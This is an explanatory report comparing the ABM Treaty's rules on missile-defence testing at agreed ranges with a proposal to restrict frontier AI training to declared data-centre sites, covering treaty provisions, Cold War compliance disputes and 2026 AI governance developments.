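# Agreed missile test ranges as a model for confining frontier AI training to declared sites

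## What is being compared, and why is it discussed now?

The missile treaties of the Cold War applied one set of rules to tests at named ranges and another to weapons ready for use. A confinement rule for artificial intelligence (AI) would similarly separate making a model from running it. States would allow the training of the most capable models, usually called frontier models, only at declared sites, meaning data centres whose location and capacity each state has reported to the others. Inference, the everyday running of an existing model, could happen anywhere. Both arrangements try to govern a technology by where an activity takes place, but they restrict different stages. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 confined deployed defences to one or two areas and exempted tests at agreed ranges from those limits, whereas a confinement rule would restrict development but not use.

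### Missiles, missile defences and test ranges

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns its engines only at the start of its flight. It then coasts along an arc, which for the longest-range types lies mostly in space, and its warhead falls to the target under gravity. An intercontinental ballistic missile can fly more than 5,500 kilometres and takes about half an hour to get from Russia to the United States. A computer can predict a coasting warhead's path from radar measurements, which makes interception conceivable, though difficult. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system consists of the radars that track the incoming warhead, the interceptor missiles that fly out to destroy it and the launchers that fire them.

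Engineers cannot prove on paper that a missile works, so they fly it over a test range, which usually has launch pads at one end, an impact area at the other, and radars and cameras in between. During the flight the missile transmits flight telemetry, data such as acceleration, engine pressure and guidance, which engineers use to work out why the flight succeeded or failed. Years of tests give a state a reliable design, but the range holds only the few missiles needed for a test, too few to make up a force.

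A weapon design becomes part of a military force when it is deployed. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that "deployed" usually means ready to launch, so a warhead on a usable missile counts, but one in a warehouse with no means of quick launch does not. For missile defences, the ABM Treaty made location matter as well as readiness. According to *ABM Treaty*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation, the parties could keep working defences only in specified deployment areas, and the limits there did not cover components being tested at agreed ranges. The same type of interceptor could therefore be a test article in one place and a deployed weapon in another.

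A rule about where an activity may take place is of little use unless the other side can see what happens there. The United States and the Soviet Union relied at first on national technical means, the treaties' term for a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. According to NTI, the ABM Treaty barred each party from interfering with the other's sensors or using deliberate concealment to defeat them. Satellites could photograph launchers and large radars, and radars could follow a test flight. Later treaties on offensive missiles added on-site inspections. The term now also appears in drafts on AI. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, the definitions section of a draft treaty on the website of a book about AI risk, applies it to satellite, aerial, cyber and signals collection and to thermal imagery, which could detect the heat from a data centre.

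### How developers make and run an AI model

A present-day AI model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called weights. Training is any computation that changes the weights. Inference is running the model to produce outputs without changing the weights.

Developers begin with pre-training. They feed the model text split into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and at every point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. A program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows and computes the gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and relative size of the adjustment to each weight. The program then subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights and moves on to the next batch of text. A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens.

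The resulting model is good at continuing text but not yet at following instructions. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more selective set of data, such as exemplary answers to questions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a piece of software, without being given exemplary answers. A grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights towards the better ones. Producing the attempts is the same operation as ordinary inference, so an RL run includes a great deal of inference. Fine-tuning and RL both change the weights, so both count as training.

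Training produces a file of weights. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model or train it further. A rule to keep the weights in one place would have to deal with this, and proposals for AI treaties mostly focus on the chips instead. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues for this approach on the grounds that algorithms and data are easy to copy and share, while computing hardware is physical and countable, and a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

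Those chips do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Manufacturers mount several of them in a server, and a data centre houses thousands of servers with their power supply and cooling. Training depends heavily on the interconnect, the network that links chips and servers, because chips working on the same model have to combine their gradients repeatedly during the run. Answering users' questions, known as inference, demands less of this network, because one server or a small group can hold a copy of the model and handle its share of requests independently. Developers can therefore spread inference over many sites more easily than a large training run.

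The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. For models that use all their weights on every token, a common approximation is that pre-training takes 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Roughly a third of this goes into the predictions and the rest into the gradient. Inference requires only the prediction, or about 2 × N FLOP per token. Pre-training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 17 days on 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Generating a 1,000-token answer with that model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, one part in thirty billion of the training run.

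A single answer therefore takes far less computation than training, but a popular service gives a great many answers. At a billion answers a day, the model in this example would use as much computation in a month of inference as in its whole pre-training. High electricity use alone does not show that a data centre trains models. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that training historically dominated spending on frontier computing, but that inference and continuing research now appear to take a growing share. Training runs have grown as well. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that the computation used for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade.

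### The status of the proposal

No published proposal appears to apply the test-range rule to AI in full, though several come close to some part of it. Searches of the web, preprints and news in late 2026 found no proposal that builds on test ranges, so the comparison has to draw on treaty texts and research on AI verification.

Restricting training while permitting inference is a familiar idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would cap training runs by FLOP and keep present applications available. A working paper of October 2026 by more than two dozen researchers would build the distinction into the hardware. Two of its authors, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained the scheme in the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.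 For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones. Under that plan, training would be restricted by the type of chip, rather than by site as under a confinement rule.

Such schemes target training partly because there is no better option. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that a ban on dangerous AI itself would be preferable, but that people understand the dangers too poorly to write one, so it uses large training runs as a proxy. This matters for the comparison because a missile test involves the weapon itself, whereas large training runs can stop being a good proxy for dangerous AI.

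The commentary in Article V of *If Anyone Builds It* favours gathering AI chips in declared facilities, where other parties could monitor their use or confirm that they are switched off. It deliberately does not require sites far from cities, whereas deterrence proposals such as *Superintelligence Strategy* ask for remote data centres. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is perhaps nearest in structure to a confinement rule. It imagines a set of trusted chips that can prove what they have computed, and separate checks that nobody conducts large training runs on other hardware. A confinement rule would need the same two parts, but with a boundary around places instead of devices.

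Comparisons with arms control are common in this literature, but they concern verification far more than siting. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* likens checking that a data centre has closed to checking that weapons have been scrapped under START, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear arms. Baker argues that states could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on AI training to a level that nuclear arms control has already managed, if they first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and set up an initial, incomplete system to build on. Daley (2026) is more wary in *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article. He cites the failed 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, where the number of inspections each side would accept reflected a political judgement about how much doubt was tolerable, not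 a finding by seismologists. If he is right, better instruments for monitoring data centres would narrow the disagreement between governments without settling it.

### The political setting in 2026

The question is being raised now because companies and governments have begun to discuss limits on AI development that no one yet has the means to apply. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow development deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they did not ask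 anyone to slow down. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, meanwhile, quotes President Trump declaring his opposition to "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

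Trump's position became harder to read in November. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he told reporters on 20 November that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for him and notes that he gave no details of the guardrails' contents or when negotiations would start. The US side had described a modest agenda beforehand. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists avoiding misunderstandings, shared practice in testing advanced models, human control and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, none of which limits training. Trump also said that day that his government would not let US companies build data centres abroad. That would restrict where computing takes place, regardless of whether the chips train models or run them.

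Proposals from within the industry have become more specific. On 22 November, Pachocki called for common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor and understand their models better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and that he named no initial value. On 30 November, Amodei outlined US legislation. As described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), his outline includes risk assessments before training and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Both plans, as reported, would regulate how capable a model may become or how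 fast its developer may proceed, but do not specify where training takes place.

Congress may take up some of this after the Democrats' large gains in the midterm elections. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. A confinement rule between countries depends on the president even more directly, because Congress cannot negotiate a treaty with China on its own.

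## What did the ABM Treaty allow at test ranges?

The ABM Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union test fixed, land-based missile defences as often as they liked, provided that the equipment stood in certain places and each side kept few launchers at its ranges. Articles III to VI of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) contain the rules that bear on testing. They left several terms undefined, and the two governments spent the next thirteen years settling the most important ones, mostly in the Standing Consultative Commission. Article XIII created this joint body to discuss compliance and ambiguous situations.

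### The exemption from the deployment limits

Article III banned deployment except in two areas per party, with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol reduced the two areas to one. Test equipment might well have come under the same ban, because Article II counted launchers, interceptors and radars as ABM components even while they were under construction, being tested or mothballed.

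Article IV exempted ABM equipment that a party used for development or testing and kept within "current or additionally agreed test ranges". The exemption did not cover an interceptor kept at a range for use in war, or a test launcher elsewhere in the country. Purpose is hard to judge from a satellite photograph, but Article IV also limited each party to fifteen ABM launchers across all its test ranges, whatever their purpose. A state that secretly meant to use its test launchers in war could therefore have added at most fifteen to the 100 it could deploy openly.

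Article IV capped the number of launchers at test ranges, but not the number of interceptors, radars or test flights. PBS, the US public broadcaster, says the treaty allowed unlimited flight testing of fixed land-based systems at identified ranges.

*Procedures Governing Dismantling or Destruction, and Notification Thereof, for ABM Systems* set out how a party had to dispose of launchers above the cap. The party had to remove an above-ground launcher from the site and demolish the part of the pad that had held the mount. For a silo launcher, it had to destroy the surface structures and remove the launch rails. It had to finish within three months of starting, but could not cover the remains with earth until six months had passed, which gave the other side's satellites time to photograph them. It reported completed work to the Commission twice a year. It could then use the associated buildings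 for anything else the treaty permitted.

### Tests that no range made legal

Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems and components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms. It also banned launchers that could fire more than one interceptor at a time and systems for reloading launchers rapidly. The exemption in Article IV applied only to the deployment limits of Article III, so a mobile ABM radar was as unlawful at a test range as anywhere else.

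*Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), a collection of interpretations from the negotiations, extends the ban to interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead. It also records that the US side took the word "mobile" to rule out any launcher or radar that was not of a permanent, fixed type, and asked in January 1972 whether the Soviet side agreed. In April the Soviet delegation replied that there was a general common understanding on the matter.

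Mobile systems were worth stopping before deployment because a state could spread a tested system across the country quickly, with little construction for satellites to detect. A fixed system takes years to build at each new site, so the other side would have some warning even if the design was ready.

The treaty did not define development. In *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank defending President Reagan's missile-defence programme, argued that development begins when a state tests a system or component against a strategic missile in flight. Under that reading, earlier work was allowed. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* lists research and laboratory testing of any type of missile defence among the permitted activities. The line between research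 and prohibited development became a serious dispute in the 1980s, when the United States wanted to test space-based weapons.

Article VI covered equipment not built for missile defence, mainly air-defence systems. Each party promised not to make such missiles, launchers or radars capable of countering strategic ballistic missiles, and not to test them "in an ABM mode". In explaining the treaty to President Nixon, the Department of State (1972) said this would prohibit, for example, modifying surface-to-air missiles so that they could hit strategic missiles. It added that the testing ban did not affect ABM tests of ABM components or ordinary tests of other equipment. A test's legality could therefore depend on the kind of equipment and what it did, as well as on the location.

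### Which places counted as test ranges

The treaty did not name any test ranges. On 26 April 1972, a month before the signing, the US delegation tried to specify them in a statement that defined a range as the area in which a party located ABM components for test purposes. The statement listed White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific for the United States, and one Soviet range near Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. The delegation also interpreted the phrase "additionally agreed" to mean that neither side would place ABM components at another range without prior agreement between the governments.

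According to *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, the Soviet delegation replied on 5 May that the two sides had a common understanding of what ABM test ranges were, that "additionally agreed" was clear enough, and that national means permitted each side to identify the current ranges. The delegation neither confirmed the American list nor repeated the condition about prior agreement, but its reply sounded like assent, and the US government treated both points as settled. In June the Department of State gave Nixon the same three locations and told him that any other range would need prior agreement.

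Satellites could show a radar or launcher, but not whether both governments regarded the place as a test range on the day they signed. That question arose in the mid-1970s in a dispute over a Soviet radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, which the American list had omitted. In public, the parties reported no difficulty. In a communiqué on the first five-year review, the Standing Consultative Commission (1977) declared that the treaty was operating effectively and needed no amendment, and described its own discussions as useful in clarifying certain provisions.

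On 1 November 1978, the US and Soviet commissioners initialled the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI*. Under the statement, a site counted as an ABM test range if it had an ABM system, or at least one ABM launcher (even an empty one) or ABM radar, in place or under construction for testing. Both parties could also test other weapons at these ranges, and their presence alone did not make them ABM components.

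The statement then listed two ranges for each party: White Sands and Kwajalein for the United States, and Sary Shagan and Kamchatka for the Soviet Union. It described all four as ranges the parties had on 26 May 1972, when the treaty was signed. This made Kamchatka a "current" range six years after the US delegation had left it out.

### How a party could add a range

The 1978 statement also made it easier to open a new range. On the American reading of 1972, a government needed the other government's consent before it put ABM components there. Under the new procedure, it could begin work first and notify the Commission within thirty days. That period began when construction or assembly started on an ABM launcher, a radar antenna or its supporting structures, and excavation did not count.

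The other party could ask for clarification of anything unclear in the notice. Under the statement, the new site would then count as an "additionally agreed test range", and the other party had no express right to veto it. In effect, each government had consented in advance to any future range that met the conditions. The United States had demanded prior agreement, but the Soviet delegation had never endorsed that demand, so the statement was a retreat from the American position more than from a joint rule.

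The requirement that a new range be consistent with the treaty still constrained the parties somewhat. In particular, a new range could not breach the promise in Article I not to deploy a defence of the whole national territory or provide a base for one. Nor did a new range allow a party more launchers, since the cap of fifteen applied to all its ranges combined.

The Arms Control Association's *DOD Mulls Missile Defense Test Site; Plan Could Violate ABM Treaty* reports that the two governments did not make the 1978 deal public until 1993. This may explain why the Heritage Foundation, writing about Reagan's programme and citing the 1972 understanding, still said that the Soviets and Americans would have to agree on any further range.

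A 2001 American plan raised the question of how much the Article I condition would restrain a state. *The Alaska Test Bed Fallacy*, by Gronlund and Wright, describes the George W. Bush administration's proposal for missile-defence facilities in Alaska, including five interceptor silos at Fort Greely. The Pentagon's missile-defence office wanted them for more realistic tests, but also said the site could serve as an "emergency defense" against a small attack from northeast Asia. Five silos alone would not have exceeded the cap, and the procedure for a new range required only a notice. But using the site for emergency defence was hard to reconcile with Article IV, which required equipment at a range to be for development or testing, and with the ban on a nationwide defence.

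The parties never had to resolve the point, because the United States gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001 and left the treaty on 13 June 2002, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. A missile-defence spokesman told VOA that construction of the new test facility at Fort Greely had to wait for the formal withdrawal, because the treaty forbade a system to protect the whole country, which was the programme's ultimate goal.

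### Testing inside a deployment area

The 1978 statement allowed testing in an ABM mode "only at test ranges or in an ABM system deployment area". The Soviet Union could therefore test components within its deployment area around Moscow, and the United States could do so within its area in North Dakota, where it had chosen to defend missile silos. Short accounts of the treaty often omit the deployment areas and state that it confined ABM testing to the ranges. The Heritage Foundation, for example, describes US testing as restricted to White Sands and Kwajalein.

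Launchers at a test range came under the cap of fifteen instead of the limits of Article III, while those in a deployment area counted towards the 100 allowed there, whatever their use. The Department of State explained in 1972 that the totals for deployment areas included equipment for training crews, not only operational components.

The ABM Treaty restricted both testing and deployment to listed places, and the lists overlapped. A rule confining frontier AI training to declared sites would restrict the location of training alone, so the treaty is not a precedent for limiting where one stage happens but not another.

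### What "tested in an ABM mode" meant

The treaty used the phrase "tested in an ABM mode" in two ways. Under Article II, an interceptor or radar counted as an ABM component if it was of a type tested in that mode, even if its owner had built it for something else. Article VI banned the parties from testing their other missiles, launchers and radars in that mode. A vague definition would have made it unclear which equipment the treaty limited and which tests it banned.

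The US delegation gave its own interpretation on 7 April 1972. It is listed among the unilateral statements because the Soviet side had not adopted it. The parties did not agree on a joint definition until 1978. Both versions rely on events that an outside observer might detect, but the 1978 definition requires more evidence that the parts of an ABM system are working together.

| Component | US interpretation, April 1972 | Joint definition, November 1978 |
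|---|---|---|
| Launcher | It launches an ABM interceptor. | It has launched an ABM interceptor. |
| Interceptor | It flies against a target on a strategic missile's trajectory, or flies in conjunction with a test of an ABM interceptor or radar at the same range, or climbs higher than defence against aircraft would require. | An ABM radar guides it, and it either attempts to intercept a strategic missile or takes off from an ABM launcher. |
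| Radar | It measures a target missile during re-entry, or takes measurements in conjunction with a test of an ABM interceptor or radar at the same range. | It tracks and guides an ABM interceptor, or tracks a strategic missile while guiding an interceptor towards it, or tracks a strategic missile in conjunction with an ABM radar that is guiding an interceptor. |

The joint definition was much narrower for radars than the American interpretation, under which measuring a suitable target during re-entry was enough. Tracking a strategic missile now counted only if the radar was also guiding an interceptor or working with another radar that was. The joint definition also dropped the altitude criterion for interceptors. It applied whether or not an attempted interception succeeded, and it excluded tests from before 26 May 1972.

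The definition covered purpose-built targets as well as real strategic missiles. The Standing Consultative Commission included any target missile whose trajectory had the characteristics of a strategic missile's over the part of the flight used in the test, but it set no speed or range threshold for those characteristics. The United States and Russia later negotiated numerical limits for defences against shorter-range missiles. According to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation*, a Congressional Research Service report, the treaty would not limit systems with interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second, as long as neither country tested them against targets with speeds above 5 kilometres per second and ranges above 3,500 kilometres.

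The joint definition is also partly circular. It identifies an ABM test by the presence of an ABM radar, interceptor or launcher, while the treaty identifies some of those components by whether their type has undergone an ABM test. Read literally, the definition might not cover an air-defence missile that an air-defence radar guided towards a strategic target. The commissioners seem to have foreseen this, as they specified that the parties should apply the definition in the light of Article VI, which separately forbade them to make other equipment capable of countering strategic missiles. If engineers later built interceptors that needed no radar guidance, the Commission would have to agree on how the phrase applied to them.

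Radars for early warning of a missile attack, for tracking objects in space and for checking treaty compliance were exempt, and all of these may have to follow strategic missiles in their ordinary work. Radars built and used only as instruments for weapon tests were also exempt. For other radars, a missile might cross the beam during normal operation. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim, 1978) recorded the parties' understanding that this did not count as tracking and gave neither side grounds to allege an ABM test.

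A test outside these exemptions restricted every radar of the same type. Once a type had been tested in an ABM mode, the 1978 statement barred the parties from deploying it "to carry out any functions", except where Articles III and IV allowed it. A party could not, for example, test a radar as part of a missile defence at Sary Shagan and then deploy copies around the country for air traffic control.

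### Radars built as test instruments

A party could have used the exemption for test instruments to build ABM radars and call them instruments. The parties addressed this by limiting both size and location.

The parties measured a radar's size by its "potential", the product of its mean emitted power in watts and its antenna area in square metres. A radar with a mean power of 10,000 watts and an antenna of 300 square metres has a potential of three million. In 1972 they assigned this value to the smaller of two large American ABM radars under construction near Grand Forks, North Dakota. They also agreed not to deploy phased-array radars with a higher potential, apart from listed exceptions. A phased array is especially useful against missiles because it steers its beam electronically instead of turning the antenna. The Department of State explained that a large enough one would have an inherent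 capacity for ABM use even if it was built for air defence or air traffic control.

Buchheim's 1978 statement applied the threshold to instrumentation radars, and *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* (1978) gave the Soviet position in identical words. A phased-array instrumentation radar with a potential above three million could be located only at an ABM test range. One at or below the threshold that measured strategic missiles in flight could be located either at an ABM test range or at a place towards which a party launched strategic missiles for testing. One at or below the threshold that made no such measurements could be located anywhere, provided that its use was consistent with the treaty. Radars without phased arrays could be located anywhere on the same condition.

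An observer could apply the rule for the largest radars without knowing exactly what they measured. But the permitted location of smaller phased-array radars depended on their use, so the parties still needed to know something about what each one did.

### Air defences at the ranges

ABM test ranges also had ordinary air-defence equipment, some of which protected the range and kept aircraft out of danger. During an ABM test, an air-defence radar could be collecting data on a strategic missile or looking for aircraft, and an observer who detected its signals would have trouble telling which.

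The 1978 statement allowed air-defence radars to do air-defence work, including range safety, at or near a range. But the parties agreed to "refrain from concurrent testing" of air-defence and ABM components at the same range. They also agreed that air-defence radars used as test instruments there would not measure strategic missiles in flight.

That wording still left room for argument, because a radar can operate during an ABM test without itself being tested. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985) introduced a rule based on timing instead of purpose. While air-defence components at a range were operating, a party would not launch strategic missiles towards the area or ABM interceptors from the range. An observer could now check whether the two activities happened at the same time, whatever reason the operator gave for switching on the radar.

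The parties made an exception for a hostile or unidentified aircraft that appeared unexpectedly during a launch. Air-defence crews could then operate their equipment, but the party responsible had to describe the circumstances to the other side as soon as possible, and within thirty days. Any further explanation was voluntary.

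## How well did the line between testing and deployment hold?

The line held for launchers and interceptors, which satellites could count. Most disputes under the ABM Treaty concerned radars, which can serve several purposes, and later space weapons, which the treaty did not describe. The Soviet Union eventually admitted to one serious breach, a radar near Krasnoyarsk built where the treaty forbade it. Several other American charges depended on terms the treaty did not define.

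### The radar at Kamchatka

In 1975 the Soviet Union dismantled a radar at its Sary Shagan test range and rebuilt it on the Kamchatka Peninsula, on the Pacific coast. US intelligence had first seen this type of radar, known in the West as Flat Twin, in 1971. It was built in modules, so the move took months, whereas most earlier anti-ballistic-missile radars had taken years to build. Soviet long-range test missiles landed on Kamchatka, so it was a good place to practise tracking warheads.

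Kamchatka was not on the 1972 American list of test ranges, so the United States held that the radar there needed prior consent under Article IV. The Soviet side replied that Kamchatka was already an ABM test range, although it had never said so before. The Americans conceded the point in the 1978 statement.

The concession did not raise the cap on test launchers, so the United States gave up little. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* nevertheless counted the Kamchatka radar among the projects that had taught Soviet engineers how to manage a missile battle. The engineers probably did gain that experience, but the treaty allowed both sides to gain it at their test ranges.

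### Air-defence radars during ABM tests

In 1973 and 1974, US intelligence observed a radar from the Soviet SA-5 anti-aircraft system operating at Sary Shagan during ABM tests. If the Soviet Union was adapting its air defences to track warheads, it could acquire a missile defence far outside the permitted areas without building any new ABM sites.

The United States interpreted the Article VI ban on testing "in an ABM mode" to cover such a radar if it took measurements in conjunction with the ABM tests, unless it was there for range safety or as a test instrument. US analysts could not tell whether it was there for either purpose. The United States raised the matter in the Commission, the Soviet Union soon stopped the activity, and the two sides agreed on a narrower definition in 1978. According to a US government report that year, the SA-5 would need far more testing, of a different kind,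 and visible changes to its other components before it could counter strategic missiles.

Accusations continued despite the definition. In November 1980, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* reported that a politician named Beard had accused the Soviet Union of testing the radar of a newer system, the SA-10, in an ABM mode on two days in 1979. Other uses of air-defence radars at Sary Shagan led to the 1985 rule against operating them during missile launches.

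In February 1990 the administration of George H. W. Bush reported that the Soviet Union had "probably" violated the ban, but also that there were no known violations of the 1978 definition. The first finding relied on the American interpretation of 1972, which the administration still applied but the Soviet Union had never accepted. Under the 1978 definition, the only one the two governments shared, the United States had no case, and Beard's charge also looks weak.

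### Mobile radars and fast reloading

Article V banned mobile ABM components even at a test range, and the Flat Twin radar's quick move to Kamchatka raised the question of whether it was mobile. A smaller radar, the Pawn Shop, was housed in a van-sized container. The Reagan administration called the development and testing of the two radars a potential violation.

The treaty did not specify how quickly a component had to be movable to count as mobile. American negotiators reportedly regarded anything that could move within a week as mobile, and told their Soviet counterparts that the word meant systems designed to move frequently during their service life. The 1978 US report estimated that a single operational site with the new equipment would take about half a year to build, and a nationwide system several years. By the negotiators' standard the Flat Twin was not mobile, though it shortened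 the warning that the ban was meant to preserve. The Bush administration conceded in 1990 that the Flat Twin was not truly mobile, but still called the Pawn Shop "road-mobile".

A similar question arose over the ban on rapid reloading. US intelligence saw Soviet crews reload two types of ABM launcher in much less than a day, and the press reported a time of about two hours. The treaty did not define "rapid". The United States detected no cases after 1983 and largely dropped the complaint.

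### Radar parts at Gomel

In early 1987 the Soviet Union dismantled Flat Twin and Pawn Shop radars at Sary Shagan. Later that year, parts of one Flat Twin and an empty Pawn Shop container appeared near an electronics factory in Gomel, in what is now Belarus. Another container turned up at Vnukovo, near Moscow. Gomel was neither a test range nor a permitted deployment area, so Articles III and IV forbade deploying ABM components there.

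The Reagan administration argued that moving substantial parts of a radar to the site amounted to starting deployment. The Soviet government answered that the Flat Twin was in pieces, the Pawn Shop container held no radar equipment, and both would be put to civilian use. It invited American inspectors, which the treaty did not require. The administration accepted but announced a violation before the inspectors went. In December 1987 they reportedly found the radars disassembled, as the Soviet government had said.

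The American argument had some force, because a state could hide a deployment by moving a radar in parts and assembling it later. But the treaty banned deployment, and a radar in pieces could not track anything. Sidney Graybeal, a former US commissioner, compared the case to sending an American radar from a test range back to its manufacturer and taking it apart there. The Soviet Union continued to deny a violation but destroyed the parts in the winter of 1988–89, and US inspectors confirmed the destruction. Soviet negotiators also proposed procedures for dismantling test radars to prevent the same question from arising again.

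### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In mid-1983, US intelligence discovered a large phased-array radar under construction north of the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. It was about 740 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory. Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. Large radars take so long to build that they would probably determine how quickly a country could build a nationwide defence, and one in the interior could help guide interceptors over the surrounding territory.

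The Soviet Union claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and the treaty allowed such radars anywhere. The United States pointed out that it resembled other Soviet early-warning radars, filled a large gap in their coverage and had no convincing use for space tracking in that position. Because the treaty's limits on a radar's location depended on its purpose, the two sides ended up arguing about what the radar was for.

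The Soviet position changed slowly. In 1985 Moscow offered to stop building the radar if the United States gave up modernised radars in Greenland and Britain. In September 1987 it let a US congressional team visit, and the next month it halted the work. It then offered to dismantle the equipment in return for American restraint on missile-defence testing. In September 1989 it agreed to demolish the whole radar without conditions, and a month later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Supreme Soviet that the radar violated the treaty.

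The radar would have been poor at managing a missile defence. The congressional team found ordinary windows, an outside power supply and no protection against nuclear blast. The radar's frequency of about 150 megahertz suited long-range warning better than the precise tracking an interceptor needs. The Soviet Union most likely chose the illegal site to save money, since covering the same gap legally would have taken one or two radars in remote northeastern Siberia. The breach was clear, but it brought the Soviet Union little closer to a nationwide defence.

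American officials disagreed about how to respond. In 1985 the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* that Pentagon officials wanted "offsetting violations", while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted old charges settled before any new agreement. The State Department preferred clearer treaty language. US delegates to the 1988 treaty review were instructed to declare that Krasnoyarsk called the treaty's viability into question, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*.

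The Soviet delegation also raised a concern at that review, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. It considered the emissions of a new radar at Vardø in Norway close to those of ABM radars tested at Kwajalein. Tests at a known range had given each side a record of what the other's ABM radars looked like, which it could use to identify suspicious equipment elsewhere.

### The broad and narrow readings

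The dispute over President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), launched in 1983, concerned whole categories of technology. SDI researchers were working on lasers, particle beams and rockets that would attack missiles from orbit. The US government had applied Article V's ban on space-based ABM systems to every technology until autumn 1985, when the Reagan administration announced a "broad" reading that limited the ban to the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972.

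The argument depended on two passages. Article II defined an ABM system as a system to counter strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Agreed Statement D, one of the interpretations attached to the treaty, covered future systems "based on other physical principles". According to NTI's summary, the parties had to discuss specific limits on any such systems in the Standing Consultative Commission.

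In *Weighing the Evidence*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Holmes and Weinrod (1987) defended the broad reading. They argued that Statement D would be pointless if Articles II and V already covered new technologies. The drafters had also written "development" and "testing" into some provisions but only "deployment" into others, including Statement D. When Secretary of State William Rogers sent the treaty to the Senate, he likewise wrote that it would not permit the "deployment" of a system without interceptors, launchers and radars. On this view, the United States could test a laser in orbit but would have to negotiate before deploying it.

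Defenders of the narrow reading answered that Article II defined an ABM system by its function, and that the word "currently" showed the list of components could change. On their reading, Statement D still had a purpose, because Article V left both sides free to develop and test new kinds of fixed, land-based defences, and the negotiators needed a rule to stop either side deploying them without further agreement. That also explains why the statement mentioned only deployment.

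The evidence from 1972 also favors the narrow reading. In a written answer to a Senate question about lasers, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird said the treaty banned developing and testing space-based systems but allowed lasers for fixed land-based ones. Senator James Buckley, one of only two senators to vote against the treaty, objected because it would prevent testing a laser in space. Rogers's letter is consistent with both readings, since both prohibited deployment. Statement D alone could support the broad reading, but that reading is hard to reconcile with what the Senate heard.

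| Activity | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research on any technology | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tests of a fixed, land-based laser at an ABM test range | Allowed | Allowed |
| Field tests of an airborne or space-based part that cannot replace a full ABM component | Allowed | Allowed |
| Full tests of a space-based laser as a missile defence | Banned | Allowed |
| Deployment of a laser defence | Not without further agreement | Not without further agreement |

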